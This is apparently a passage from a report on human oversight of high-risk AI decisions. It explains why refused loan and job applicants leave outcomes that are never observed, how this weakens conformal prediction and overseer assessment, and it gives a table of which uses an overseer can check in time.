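Conformal prediction and trials both require cases where the right answer is known. A person can determine an applicant's last occupation from the CV, but the right answer for a hiring decision or a credit refusal becomes known late or never.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The bank approves 700 of them, and 35 eventually default. The bank learns this over several years, and may well have replaced the model by then. It never learns whether the 300 people it refused would have repaid. If 20% of them would have defaulted, the bank turned away 240 people who would have repaid; if 60%, it turned away 120. The bank's records are the same in both cases. A system could wrongly refuse every self-employed applicant and still have an excellent record on the loans it approved.

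This also makes the loan officer hard to assess. The bank eventually learns whether the officer was right to approve someone the system would have refused, but it never learns whether the officer was right to uphold a refusal. It can therefore measure only some of the quantities in the signal detection condition, which compares errors corrected with correct outputs spoiled. An officer who is blamed for every bad loan but never for a mistaken refusal also has a reason to uphold refusals.

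The missing outcomes also undermine the conformal guarantee, which requires new cases to resemble the old ones. The bank can calibrate the method only on people to whom it lent money, but many of the next applicants will resemble people it refused. The bank could not detect this mismatch from the output.

A bank can recover some of the missing information by lending to a random sample of the people it would otherwise refuse. If it lends to 50 of the 300 and 10 default, the default rate among all 300 is probably between 10% and 34%. That range is wide and ten bad loans are expensive, but the bank could narrow the range by repeating the exercise every year. Few employers would hire at random from the bottom of a ranking, so they usually compare the ranking with the judgements of experienced recruiters. A conformal list calibrated on those judgements would contain the recruiters' answer 90%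 of the time, so it would also reflect their prejudices.

### A correct output is not yet a reason

Even where an answer can be checked, people may want more than the answer. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician who leads a project to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, said we learn nothing about mathematics from Claude's result. Buzzard did not doubt the result, and in statements to Anthropic he called it an extraordinary achievement. Anthropic does not think a computer-checked proof should replace an explanation people can understand.

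These checks don't tell a refused borrower the reason for the decision, even though the borrower may have a legal right to an explanation. Saying that the system made no errors in 300 trials gives every applicant the same answer, and a conformal prediction set that contains only "refuse" doesn't explain the refusal either.

### Which high-risk uses an overseer can check in time

Gaube and colleagues write that an overseer's success at catching errors depends on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the overseer's ability and the interventions available. Errors are much easier to detect in some high-risk uses than in others. The table sorts the main uses by whether an overseer can check the output before it affects someone. The sorting is a judgement, and the details of a particular system could move it up or down the table.

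| High-risk use | Checkable in time? | What the overseer can check | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a face to a name | Mostly | The two images and identity documents | Little, if the images are clear |
| Calculating a welfare benefit | Mostly | Payslips and the rules | Undeclared income |
| Legal research for a judge | Mostly | Whether the cited laws and rulings exist and support the point | Relevant rulings that the tool missed |
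| Controlling a water or power supply | Partly | Whether commands stay within safe limits, by proof or simulation | Conditions that the proof or simulation left out |
| Finding disease on a scan | Partly | The scan itself, a second reader, further tests | Disease missed in patients whom nobody re-examines |
| Marking exams | Partly | A sample of answers, marked again | Errors outside the sample |
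| Ranking emergency calls | Hardly | The caller's words, for a few seconds | How urgent the case really was, until help arrives |
| Scoring borrowers | Hardly | The facts in the file | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Ranking job applicants | Hardly | The facts taken from the CV | How rejected applicants would have performed |
| Predicting reoffending | Hardly | The criminal record | What a detained person would have done if free |
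| Assessing asylum claims | Hardly | Documents and reports on the country | What would happen to the person on return |

A timely check can still be a poor one. The Act requires two people to confirm certain face matches because one person can be wrong. Robodebt's debts were easy to check against payslips, but the scheme ran for years because it had removed the staff who used to check them.

Emergency calls differ from the other uses near the bottom of the table because staff learn within hours how urgent a call was. That is too late to help the caller, but a supervisor who reviews last week's calls can find out which kinds the system ranks too low and have it corrected. A lender cannot do the same for refused borrowers, because no later review will show whether they would have repaid.

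Most of these uses combine statements that an overseer can check with a prediction that they cannot. This supports the hybrid described earlier, in which a language model only extracts facts from the CV and a readable formula scores them. An applicant could dispute the facts the hybrid used, but the overseer still would not know how the rejected applicants would have performed.
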